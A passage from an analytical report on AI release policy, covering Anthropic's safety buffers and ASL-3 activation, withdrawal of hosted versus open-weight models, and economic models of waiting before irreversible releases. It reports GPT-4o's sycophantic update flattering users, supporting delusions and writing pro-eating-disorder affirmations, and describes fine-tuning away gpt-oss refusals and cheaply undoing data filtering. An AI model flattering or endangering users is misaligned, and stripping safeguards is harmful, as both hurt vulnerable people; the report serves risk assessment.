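where $m$ is the margin, $g$ the growth rate, $T$ the testing interval and $B$ the time needed to build the safeguard. Any error in the test comes on top. Testing every month would reduce the margin to 10 points. Having the safeguard ready in advance would reduce it to 6, and so would halting the model's progress during the building work.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy worked in a similar way. Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, and every three months. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computing a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. The tests were meant to give warning while the dangerous level was still a sixfold increase away. Anthropic would pause training if the necessary protections were missing when a test gave warning, so the sixfold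 margin had to cover increases between tests and during testing, but not while safeguards were being built. A fourfold increase between tests left room for a further 1.5-fold increase during testing.

The policy set no growth rate, so converting the buffer into time requires assuming one. Because compute grows by multiplication, the formula applies to its logarithm. If effective compute rises fourfold in a year, a sixfold buffer lasts about 15 months, leaving a year after a three-month testing interval. If it rises fourfold in three months, the buffer lasts less than four months, leaving under four weeks after testing. Each time the growth rate doubles, the buffer has to be squared to last as long, for example from sixfold to 36-fold.

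Anthropic found that it could not reliably establish the buffer. According to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), it disclosed in October 2024 that its tests in one area had not been designed to show a sixfold gap, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. It had relied on observation and rough forecasts. Some tests had also left out basic ways to draw out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Leaving these out can make a model look further from danger than it is. The latest round of tests had also finished three days late. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between rounds to six months to avoid rushed tests.

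The longer interval may produce better measurements, but it also allows effective compute to grow more between them. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, it rises by about 40% in three months and doubles in six. Whether the change improved safety depends on how much error the extra time removed, which Anthropic did not quantify.

### The activation of ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic prepared a safeguard before it knew it needed one. Its policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 added stronger measures against misuse and theft of the model's weights. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if Anthropic had not yet established that the model was far enough below that threshold.

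According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, was far enough below the threshold not to need AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, but it had improved on some related tasks. After that launch, the company decided to give its next most advanced model those protections whether or not tests showed a need. It wanted the measures ready in time and expected to have to correct them in use. It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May.

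The most closely watched test asked small groups of people to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) says the groups had eight to ten people and up to two days. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to *Claude 4*, a summary of the model's published test results, the internet group scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, each plus or minus 13 points, a 2.53-fold improvement. Anthropic had set its limit for acceptable risk at 2.8-fold, and judged the result too close to that limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

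The trial could hardly have settled the matter. If the 13 points mark the plausible range for each group, the true improvement could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 6.3-fold, so it could be below or above the limit. Other evidence was mixed. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* reports that expert testers saw substantially higher risk in parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not sure the model posed a severe bioweapons risk, but had not ruled it out.

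Acting on such weak evidence can still be right. A fully effective safeguard is worth using whenever the probability of danger exceeds $C/L$, where $C$ is the burden of using the safeguard and $L$ is the loss from going without it if the model is dangerous. If the loss is a thousand times the burden, any probability above 0.1% is enough. To justify safeguards for Opus 4, Anthropic only needed to show that it could not get the probability of danger low enough, not that the model was dangerous.

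The safeguards imposed a real but manageable burden. Filters that check each request and answer used a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls. One required a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights. Another limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, so that copying the large weight files would take a thief a long time. Security and related work occupied 5.2% of staff. Anthropic described the arrangement as provisional, and its *Activating ASL3 protections* left open removing the measures if the model proved to be below the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) called the burden on its operations reasonable.

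Critics questioned both the evidence and the protection. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the tests of eight AI developers. They found that models quickly reached near-perfect scores on most published question sets, and that companies revealed little about their other tests. A low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is harder to interpret, because answering questions is different from working in a laboratory. They also noticed that Anthropic defined significant additional risk in its trial as a fivefold improvement. Starting from 25%, that would require a score of 125%, which no model could reach if scores stop at 100%. Even so, Ho and Berg thought the activation was largely justified, because the tests could not rule out the danger.

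The new filters initially covered only biological weapons, so, as *Claude 4 you safety and alignment* points out, they did not cover the attacks that outsiders had demonstrated with chemical weapons questions. Anthropic announced ASL-3 on May 22 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). On May 14, it had revised the security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to systems that handle the weights. Anthropic called the revision minor, but an employee with access could pass the weights to the people the filters are supposed to stop.

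Another complaint concerned the order in which Anthropic defined its safety levels and trained its models. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 abilities and their warning signs before it trained any ASL-3 model. By May 2025 it had defined some thresholds above ASL-3 and concluded that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, but in February 2026 it acknowledged that its higher levels were still largely undefined. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay from the time of the launch, stresses that such policies are voluntary. A developer can therefore rewrite a precedence constraint when it becomes inconvenient.

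### When a threshold can no longer be ruled out

By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly. Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. It had supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but those results were also ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. In terms of the margin formula, if a test takes longer than the gap between models, its measure of danger is out of date when it finishes.

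Using the stronger safeguard whenever the danger is uncertain works well while that safeguard is practical, but this gets harder at higher levels. Anthropic said that some of the protections it had envisaged might be impossible for one company to build alone, and that it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to join in because it was uncertain about the danger.

The same difficulty arose with a threshold for AI that can do AI research. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. A later version of the threshold referred to AI doubling the rate of progress, and in April 2026 the company had to clarify that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

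If a model had crossed the original threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals, and how the company had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, rather than relying on a judgement about whether the model had crossed the threshold. It had promised such a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so the analysis would be done even if the judgement about the threshold was wrong.

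## Which steps can be taken back, and which cannot?

On a planner's map, a step that the developer can undo has arrows in both directions, and an irreversible step has only one. Most real steps fall somewhere in between. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot undo what people did with the model in the meantime. How reversible a step is depends on the chance that withdrawal works, what it costs, and how much harm happens before it takes effect. If a step turns out to be a mistake, the developer should expect to lose

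$$h\,t + K + (1-p)\,H$$

Here $h$ is the harm per day, $t$ the number of days before withdrawal takes effect, $K$ the cost of withdrawing, $p$ the chance that it works, and $H$ the later harm if it fails.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model does 2 units of harm a day and the developer takes five days to notice and act. Withdrawing a hosted model causes a loss of 10 units and works 99% of the time, and failure leads to 1,000 units of later harm. The expected loss is 10 units from the first five days, 10 from the withdrawal and 10 from the 1% chance that it fails, or 30 in total. If the developer had published the weights, withdrawal could not work and would not be worth attempting, so the loss would be 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 units. If there is a 5% chance that the release is a mistake, the expected loss is 1.5 units for the hosted model and 50.5 for the published weights. Publishing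 the weights then makes sense only if it brings at least 49 units more benefit than hosting.

### Hosted access and the GPT-4o withdrawal

A hosted model stays on the developer's computers, and users reach it over the internet. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million active users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the updated model was too eager to please. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

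Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which free users got first, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The rollback took about 24 hours, less time than it had taken to notice the problem.

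The harm during those days is hard to measure. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a Bloomberg story in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. Restoring the old version does not help a person who has already acted on such a reply.

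OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery, and people in a small trial liked the update. On the map, OpenAI had moved back to a state without the safeguard, though it thought it was making a modest improvement.

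Developers can also weaken their promises. Anthropic, for example, narrowed its security standard about a week before it activated the protections for Claude Opus 4. A planner who counts a safeguard or a promise as finished should therefore also include the step that would undo it, and ask who could take that step.

Withdrawal also gets harder as people come to depend on a model. After the rollback, OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of even a year earlier. OpenAI was removing a change that was only days old, and it had a recent version to go back to. Removing a model that people have relied on for a year is harder, even though the developer can still turn it off.

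### What leaves with the user

Vetted access is easier to withdraw than public access because the developer knows who the users are and can close individual accounts. But the developer cannot take back what users have already learned, such as a list of unpatched flaws that the model found.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists other ways restricted models can get out: theft of the weights, resale of access by intermediaries, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Stolen weights are about as hard to recall as published ones, and the developer may not know about the theft. If the thief keeps the weights private, fewer people can misuse them than if they had been published, but defenders outside the company can't use them either.

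Distillation can turn a reversible step into an irreversible one. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to train its model Kimi K3. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, so if Kratsios is right, anyone can now download some of the ability that Anthropic offered only through its own service. Anthropic can close the accounts that supplied the outputs, but this does not change the published weights.

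Nobody can take back a published method, though it may become less dangerous once people fix the weakness it exploits. Researchers therefore have to decide how much to reveal before publishing. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that data filtering, a common safeguard, took few resources to undo, and acknowledged that this finding might be hazardous. They published it because it showed a need for other safeguards, but withheld the models, the filtered data and the retraining code.

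### Publishing the weights

A developer can delete an open-weight model's download page, but people who already have the files can keep running, altering and sharing them. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), says there is no way to carry out "a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

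A model's size can delay the harm from releasing it. Commey notes that people can use a release as large as Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters, only if they also have what they need to run it. But the files remain available, so more people will be able to run the model as computing gets cheaper.

Users can also remove the safeguards inside the files. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but other people circulate versions with that training removed. CTC Sentinel (2026) describes a pilot test of many models by Tech Against Terrorism, in which such altered versions had almost no guardrails left. Only the developer can switch off a hosted model's safeguards, unless someone breaks in, but any user can do it with open weights, so a planner has to assume that somebody will.

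### Testing the worst version of gpt-oss

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer needs to know how dangerous other people could make the model. OpenAI tried to find this out before it released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they made the model as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

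They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without reducing its other abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and material from experts, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

The biology version improved a great deal, but it scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and it led on that one by one point. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek R1. The extra hacking practice made little difference, because most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and trouble with tools. In simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints.

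OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High", the relevant capability threshold in its policy. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered gpt-oss did not reach that threshold either. The company also found that another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss's scores on most biology tests.

This was a much better test than checking how often the released version refuses, but an attacker may eventually do more than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and someone could train the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They were also limited to the techniques of 2025, and people will still have the weights when better techniques appear. The safety margin for published weights therefore has to last as long as anyone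 uses them, whereas the margin for a hosted model only has to last until the next safeguard is ready.

Wallace and colleagues themselves point out another drawback of comparing a new model with existing open ones. A series of releases can raise ability to a dangerous level even if no single release adds much. Suppose a developer may publish any model that scores no more than 3 points above the best open model. After ten such releases, the best open model could be 30 points better, even though every developer had followed the rule. Nobody can withdraw the earlier models, so the standard of comparison can only rise. A limit on the absolute level of ability avoids this problem.

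### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot made this kind of comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3. When it launched the model in October 2026, the company said it aimed not to publish weights that would advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). "Absolute" is a little misleading, because other companies' models set the frontier, and it moves when they improve.

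The model's hacking ability had grown steadily during training, although nobody had tried to teach it. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) says Moonshot traced the growth to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in a later stage. The company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program.

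| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

These scores, which Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, show that the cuts succeeded by Moonshot's relative standard. They doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and lowered its score from above the DeepSeek model's to below it. But the score still rose by 48 points, compared with the 57 it would have risen without the cuts, so they removed only about a sixth of the increase. A model that solves 81% of such tasks is a strong hacking tool, regardless of which other models people can download.

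Moonshot took the reversible step first. It offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API from October 23, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by November 4. During those 12 days, the company could still have decided not to release them. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights were on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by November 5. A delay like this is useful only if someone looks for problems during it and a bad result would stop the release.

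### Does filtering the training data last?

Removing dangerous material from the training data seems like the natural safeguard for open-weight models, because users cannot switch off a filter that was applied before training. Whether the safeguard lasts depends on how hard it is to teach the model the removed material later.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training and did not reduce the models' other abilities. When developers add safeguards after training, users can generally undo them with at most a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biological text.

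However, a filtered model could still answer questions about the missing material if the user supplied a passage containing the answer. Another technique, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped against this. But none of the defences tested held up when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied such a passage.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had suitable text could undo this filtering, even at ten thousand steps, for less than $100 of computing. They ran their own tests on protein-sequence models, which developers usually release with open weights. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but left them about as good at most others. Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for under $80, even in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters.

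Two of their findings are more encouraging. Recovery took more resources in larger models, so it could become an obstacle for much larger ones. And a model without data on one family of viruses learned little about it from data on the others. An attacker therefore needs the missing data, which is a reason to restrict the most dangerous data sets before anyone publishes the weights. For viral proteins it is mostly too late, because the sequences are already public.

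Later work has tried to improve on plain filtering. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, which spares more of the useful text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combine filtering with training steps that make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one after every 50 ordinary steps. They use medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

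In a model with about 1 billion parameters, reversing the filter alone took 0.1 million tokens of medical text. With the extra measure it took 2.09 million, about 20 times as many, while a method applied after training raised the number only about 1.5 times. In the smallest model tested, the extra measure raised it only about three times, so the advantage may grow further with size. But nobody has shown that this trend continues up to models with trillions of parameters. At the prices that Maiwald and colleagues use, retraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 2 million tokens costs a few cents, which is too little to stop anyone.

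Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Knowledge about particular viruses is in documents that a developer can find and remove. Hacking draws on the same understanding of code that customers pay for, which helps explain why Moonshot's cuts had a limited effect. A milder filter may have no noticeable effect. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biological data in the training of gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

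Another approach is to confine the risky knowledge to a small part of the model during training and remove that part before release. Maiwald and colleagues note that this gives the developer two models from one training run, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. The developer could then publish the reduced model's weights and still use access tiers for the dangerous ability, which would remain only in the hosted version.

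### The case for open weights

People who favour open weights can accept all this and still think publication is worth it. Researchers outside the company can study the model itself instead of only its answers. Customers can keep private data on their own machines, and smaller firms can compete without building a model from nothing. The lack of a recall also protects users, because the developer cannot raise the price of a copy they already have, change how it behaves or take it away. By contrast, during the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI controlled both the faulty update and its removal for hundreds of millions of people.

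Moonshot also makes a security argument for open models, saying that they help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. Commey adds that many independent defenders cover a wider range of programs, languages and settings than a few selected partners would, however many copies of the model those partners ran. Withholding a model may delay these defenders more than it delays well-funded attackers, who have other ways to get something similar.

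Commey combines these considerations in one measure of the value of a release policy $r$:

$$W(r) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,\big[\,b_r(t) - H_r(t)\,\big]\,dt \; - \; I_r$$

The integral adds up the benefits $b_r$ minus the expected harm $H_r$ over time, discounting the future at the rate $\rho$. The last term, $I_r$, is a one-time penalty for losses that persist because nobody can reverse the step. It excludes ordinary misuse, which is already in $H_r$. In the standard version of the model, the penalty is positive for open weights and zero for hosted access. But hosted access can also cause lasting losses, for example if someone breaks into the provider, a government captures it, or one failure hits every customer at once. Any of the four policies Commey compares can be best, including immediate publication with few restrictions, depending on the values assumed.

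Losing the ability to recall a model is therefore a drawback to weigh against the benefits. It may be a small one for a model with modest abilities, but it grows with the harm that the worst altered version could do.

### What must exist before publication

A developer that moves from hosting a model to publishing it loses some safeguards entirely and keeps others in a weaker form.

| Safeguard | While the developer hosts the model | In published copies |
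|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers, monitoring, closing accounts | The developer runs and improves them | Users can leave them out |
| Training to refuse | Stops many harmful requests | Deters casual misuse, but users can remove it |
| Filtering the training data | Reduces the dangerous ability | Lasts until someone retrains the model or supplies the missing information |
| Patches in outside software | Protect whoever installs them | Protect equally well, even against altered copies |

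The developer can publish a safer version later, but people who want the dangerous one will keep it. For the same reason, releasing a smaller model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, makes the first release less risky but no easier to undo.

In the five-step example, public access was safe once the misuse filters and the patches were complete. If the last step is publishing the weights, the misuse filters no longer help, because they run only on the developer's computers. Three other things must come first. The developer must remove the dangerous material during training, since it cannot remove it from copies that other people hold. It must test the worst version that a capable attacker could make, including one retrained on the removed material, while it can still act on the result. And if that version could exploit flaws in outside software, enough users must have installed the patches. Users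 can keep patching after the release, but the developer cannot limit what attackers do with the model in the meantime.

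## When is it worth waiting to learn more?

A developer that is about to publish a model's weights can publish them, decide not to, or postpone the decision. Waiting keeps the choice open, but it gives up any benefits the release would have brought in the meantime.

### A release in two periods

Suppose a release earns 10 units in each of two periods, but there is a 20% chance that it turns harmful and causes a loss of 60 in the second. The developer has no way to withdraw it. On average, releasing now is worth

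$$10 + 0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 60 = 6$$

If the developer had to choose between now and never, it should release. But suppose it can hold the model back for one period and find out by then whether the release would be harmful. It will then release only if the model is safe, which is worth

$$0.8 \times 10 = 8$$

Waiting is better by 2 units, because it gives up a certain gain of 10 to avoid an average loss of 12. More generally, suppose the release earns $b$ during the wait and has probability $p$ of turning harmful, with a loss of $L$. If the developer could withdraw it before the harm begins with probability $w$, waiting for the truth is better when

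$$(1-w)\,p\,L > b$$

In the example, waiting is worthwhile only if $12(1-w) > 10$, so the developer should release now if withdrawing the model works more than one time in six. Waiting can therefore be a mistake even when withdrawal is unreliable.

The quality of the evidence matters as much. Suppose waiting reveals the truth with probability $r$, and otherwise the developer learns nothing. Without new information, a release in the second period would lose 4 units on average, so the developer would not release at all. Waiting is therefore worth $8r$, which is better than releasing now only if $r$ is above 75%.

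| | Release now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| No withdrawal; waiting always reveals the truth | 6 | 8 |
| Withdrawal works half the time | 12 | 8 |
| Waiting reveals the truth half the time | 6 | 4 |
| Withdrawal works 10% of the time; waiting reveals the truth 90% of the time | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The answer also depends on the 20% chance of harm, which in practice would be a guess. If the model can't be withdrawn after release and waiting would provide perfect evidence, waiting is better when the chance of harm is above about 17%. Releasing now has a positive expected value when the chance is below about 29%. Between those figures, a developer that checks only whether expected benefits exceed expected harms will release a model it should have held back.

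A developer that can also host the model has a better plan than either. Suppose hosting earns 7 units per period and the developer can always withdraw a hosted model in time. Hosting the model first, then publishing the weights in the second period only if they are safe, is worth 7 + 8 = 15. Moonshot used this order for Kimi K3.1 Pro, though it left only 12 days between the two steps.

### Irreversible investment

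The argument comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when development is permanent and nobody knows how much people will later value the land in its natural state. They found that the prospect of learning more is a reason to put off an irreversible step, even if waiting has drawbacks and the decision-maker does not dislike risk. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, call this the irreversibility effect.

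*Quasi-option value* is the economic term for the value that learning adds to keeping a choice open. In the release example it is 8 units, because waiting is worth 8 if the developer learns the truth and nothing if it doesn't. Waiting and learning the truth is only 2 units better than releasing now, which is worth 6.

Other economists applied the idea to companies, and *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) sets out the resulting theory. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) shows that a company can do better by waiting even when a project is worth at least what it costs, which business schools usually teach is reason enough to invest. In the paper's example, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal odds. At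 10% interest the factory is worth $1,100 today, so building it now gains $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386.

In Pindyck's terms, a company that builds the factory gives up its option to decide later, and should count the option's value as part of the cost. That brings the full cost to $800 + $386 = $1,186, which is more than the factory is worth. Building at once makes sense only if the factory costs less than $642, so it must be worth at least about 1.7 times its cost. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under reasonable assumptions a company should often wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

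Waiting for news helps only if the news could change the decision. Suppose the widget price could move only to $125 or $75. The factory would be profitable at either price, so the company would build it whatever it learned. Waiting would be worth about $273, less than the $300 from building now.

### A new technology across a whole economy

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend the argument from one decision to an economy with many sectors. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI, whose quality grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, which is greater the more capable the technology has become. Each of these sectors also has a probability $\eta$ of being unable to switch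 back.

Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each quiet year is mildly good news. If $\mu$ is the current probability that one is coming, and $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, then $\mu$ changes by

$$\dot{\mu} = -\lambda\,\mu\,(1-\mu)$$

per year. Acemoglu and Lensman start with $\mu$ at 20% and suppose that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. The first quiet year lowers the probability only to 19.2%, and 20 quiet years lower it to 8.4%. Confidence grows slowly because a dangerous technology would have a 37% chance of causing no disaster in its first 20 years.

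When damage is large, a sector should adopt the new technology if

$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O} + \frac{(\delta-\alpha)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

Here $Q_O$ and $Q_N$ are the qualities of the old and new technologies, and $g_O$ and $g_N$ are their growth rates. $\alpha$ measures how well the new technology suits the sector, $\delta$ measures the damage it would do there, and $\rho$ is society's discount rate. The left side is the extra output the sector gains now. The right side is the chance of a disaster per year, $\mu\lambda$, times the chance of being stuck with the technology, times the value of everything lost afterwards.

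This is the condition from the two-period example with $\eta$ in place of $1-w$. If every sector could always switch back, $\eta$ would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better, however much damage it might do.

Sectors with low damage adopt first because the right side rises with $\delta$. Others follow as years without a disaster lower $\mu$ and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up, since each halving of $\mu$ roughly doubles the damage a sector can risk. A sector that can easily switch back may also adopt before a less dangerous one that can't.

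Faster growth in the new technology increases the gain from adopting it, but also the damage, because a more capable technology does more harm. It also makes distant losses count for more. With $\rho$ at 4%, a permanent loss that starts at 1 unit a year and grows with the technology is worth 71 units today if growth is 2.6%, and 500 if growth is 3.8%. A short delay gives up only a small part of the very large benefits that a fast-growing technology would bring over time.

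In their numerical example, the old technology grows by 2% a year, the two technologies start out equally good, and half of the sectors using the new one would be stuck with it after a disaster. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years at the slower growth rate and almost 60 at the faster one. Their formula gives these shares along the way:

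| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Sectors that should have adopted, at 2.6% growth | At 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

The faster technology is slightly ahead at year 20, because it became clearly better than the old one sooner, but it has fallen behind by year 30. The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of 3.8%, which is very close to the 4% discount rate. If the damage in a sector would be smaller than the technology's output there, the result reverses, and faster growth is a reason for faster adoption.

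The decades-long waits in the table depend mostly on how long dangers take to appear. If a disaster would arrive after one year on average instead of 20, the same formula gives full adoption after about seven years with 2.6% growth. AI developers usually make release decisions over weeks or months, so the factors that lengthen or shorten the wait are more useful to them than the number of years. They should wait longer if the model would be hard to withdraw or if its dangers would take a long time to show.

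Companies left to themselves adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's cases, companies count only the square root of the damage they cause, so a damage of 4 counts as 2. They then reach full adoption in about 30 years when 40 would be best, or in about 40 years when almost 60 would be best. Companies can also adopt uses in the wrong order. Using AI to spread disinformation on social media might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms, so a very dangerous use could come first.

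A tax at the same rate in every sector can delay adoption but can't correct the order in which sectors adopt. Separate taxes for each sector could correct it, if the government knew enough to set them. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a simpler rule, which they call a regulatory sandbox. Sectors with low potential damage are free to adopt, and the others must wait until a set date. They prove that some such rule always improves on no regulation. The rule needs much less information than a full set of taxes, although the government must still know roughly which uses are the most dangerous.

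Acemoglu and Lensman assume in their economic model that society learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. They acknowledge that early use could teach people more, or could itself increase the risk. They also note that faster adoption may be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, gives a different reason to delay commitment when AI is improving quickly, this time for a company that buys AI. A company that builds its systems around today's models may capture only a fraction of later improvements, so the faster models improve, the more it can gain by waiting. Running a small pilot in the meantime is better than only waiting if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs.

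### Testing on a few people first

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) examines how a regulator should use limited tests of this kind. In its economic model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone at once or try it on a limited number of people, which may show how harmful the system is. In the second period, the regulator either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

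If the expected benefit of an immediate release exceeds the expected harm, the regulator should allow it without a trial. Otherwise it should permit a trial of limited size. A trial on $n$ people produces useful information with probability $(n/k)^a$, where $k$ is the number needed to be certain and $a$ is less than 1, so the first testers teach the most. The best size is

$$n = k\left(\frac{a\,\Lambda\,N}{k}\right)^{1/(1-a)}$$

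up to a maximum of $k$. $N$ is the whole population. $\Lambda$ compares two amounts: the gain that each member of the public can expect from a better-informed decision later, and the net harm expected from adding one more tester now.

For example, in a population of 1 million with $k$ = 10,000, $a$ = 0.5 and $\Lambda$ = 1%, the best trial has 2,500 people and a 50% chance of producing an answer. A developer that worries less about harm to others will use a higher $\Lambda$. At 2%, it would want all 10,000 testers.

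One kind of tax lets the developer choose whether to release, then charges it for any damage that happens. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. But suppose a release would earn 10 units and might do 100 units of damage. The regulator puts the chance of damage at 20%, and the developer puts it at 5%. The developer expects to pay only 5 and goes ahead, although the regulator expects damage of 20. If the company would go bankrupt before paying 100, the tax deters it even less.

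A regulator could instead tax developers in advance for the expected damage. A tax of 20 would stop this release. Setting a tax that leads to trials of the right size is harder, because the right size also depends on what the developer expects to learn, which only the developer knows. If the regulator asked, developers would pretend to be more pessimistic than they are to pay less. A single tax rate for all developers can make trials the right size only on average.

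A limit on the number of testers avoids this problem. In the model, every developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator and wants a trial at least as large, so each tests up to the limit whatever it privately believes. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that the limit, followed by approval or withdrawal, produces the best outcome for society according to the regulator's beliefs. If the optimistic developer is right about the risk, the limit needlessly holds back a useful product.

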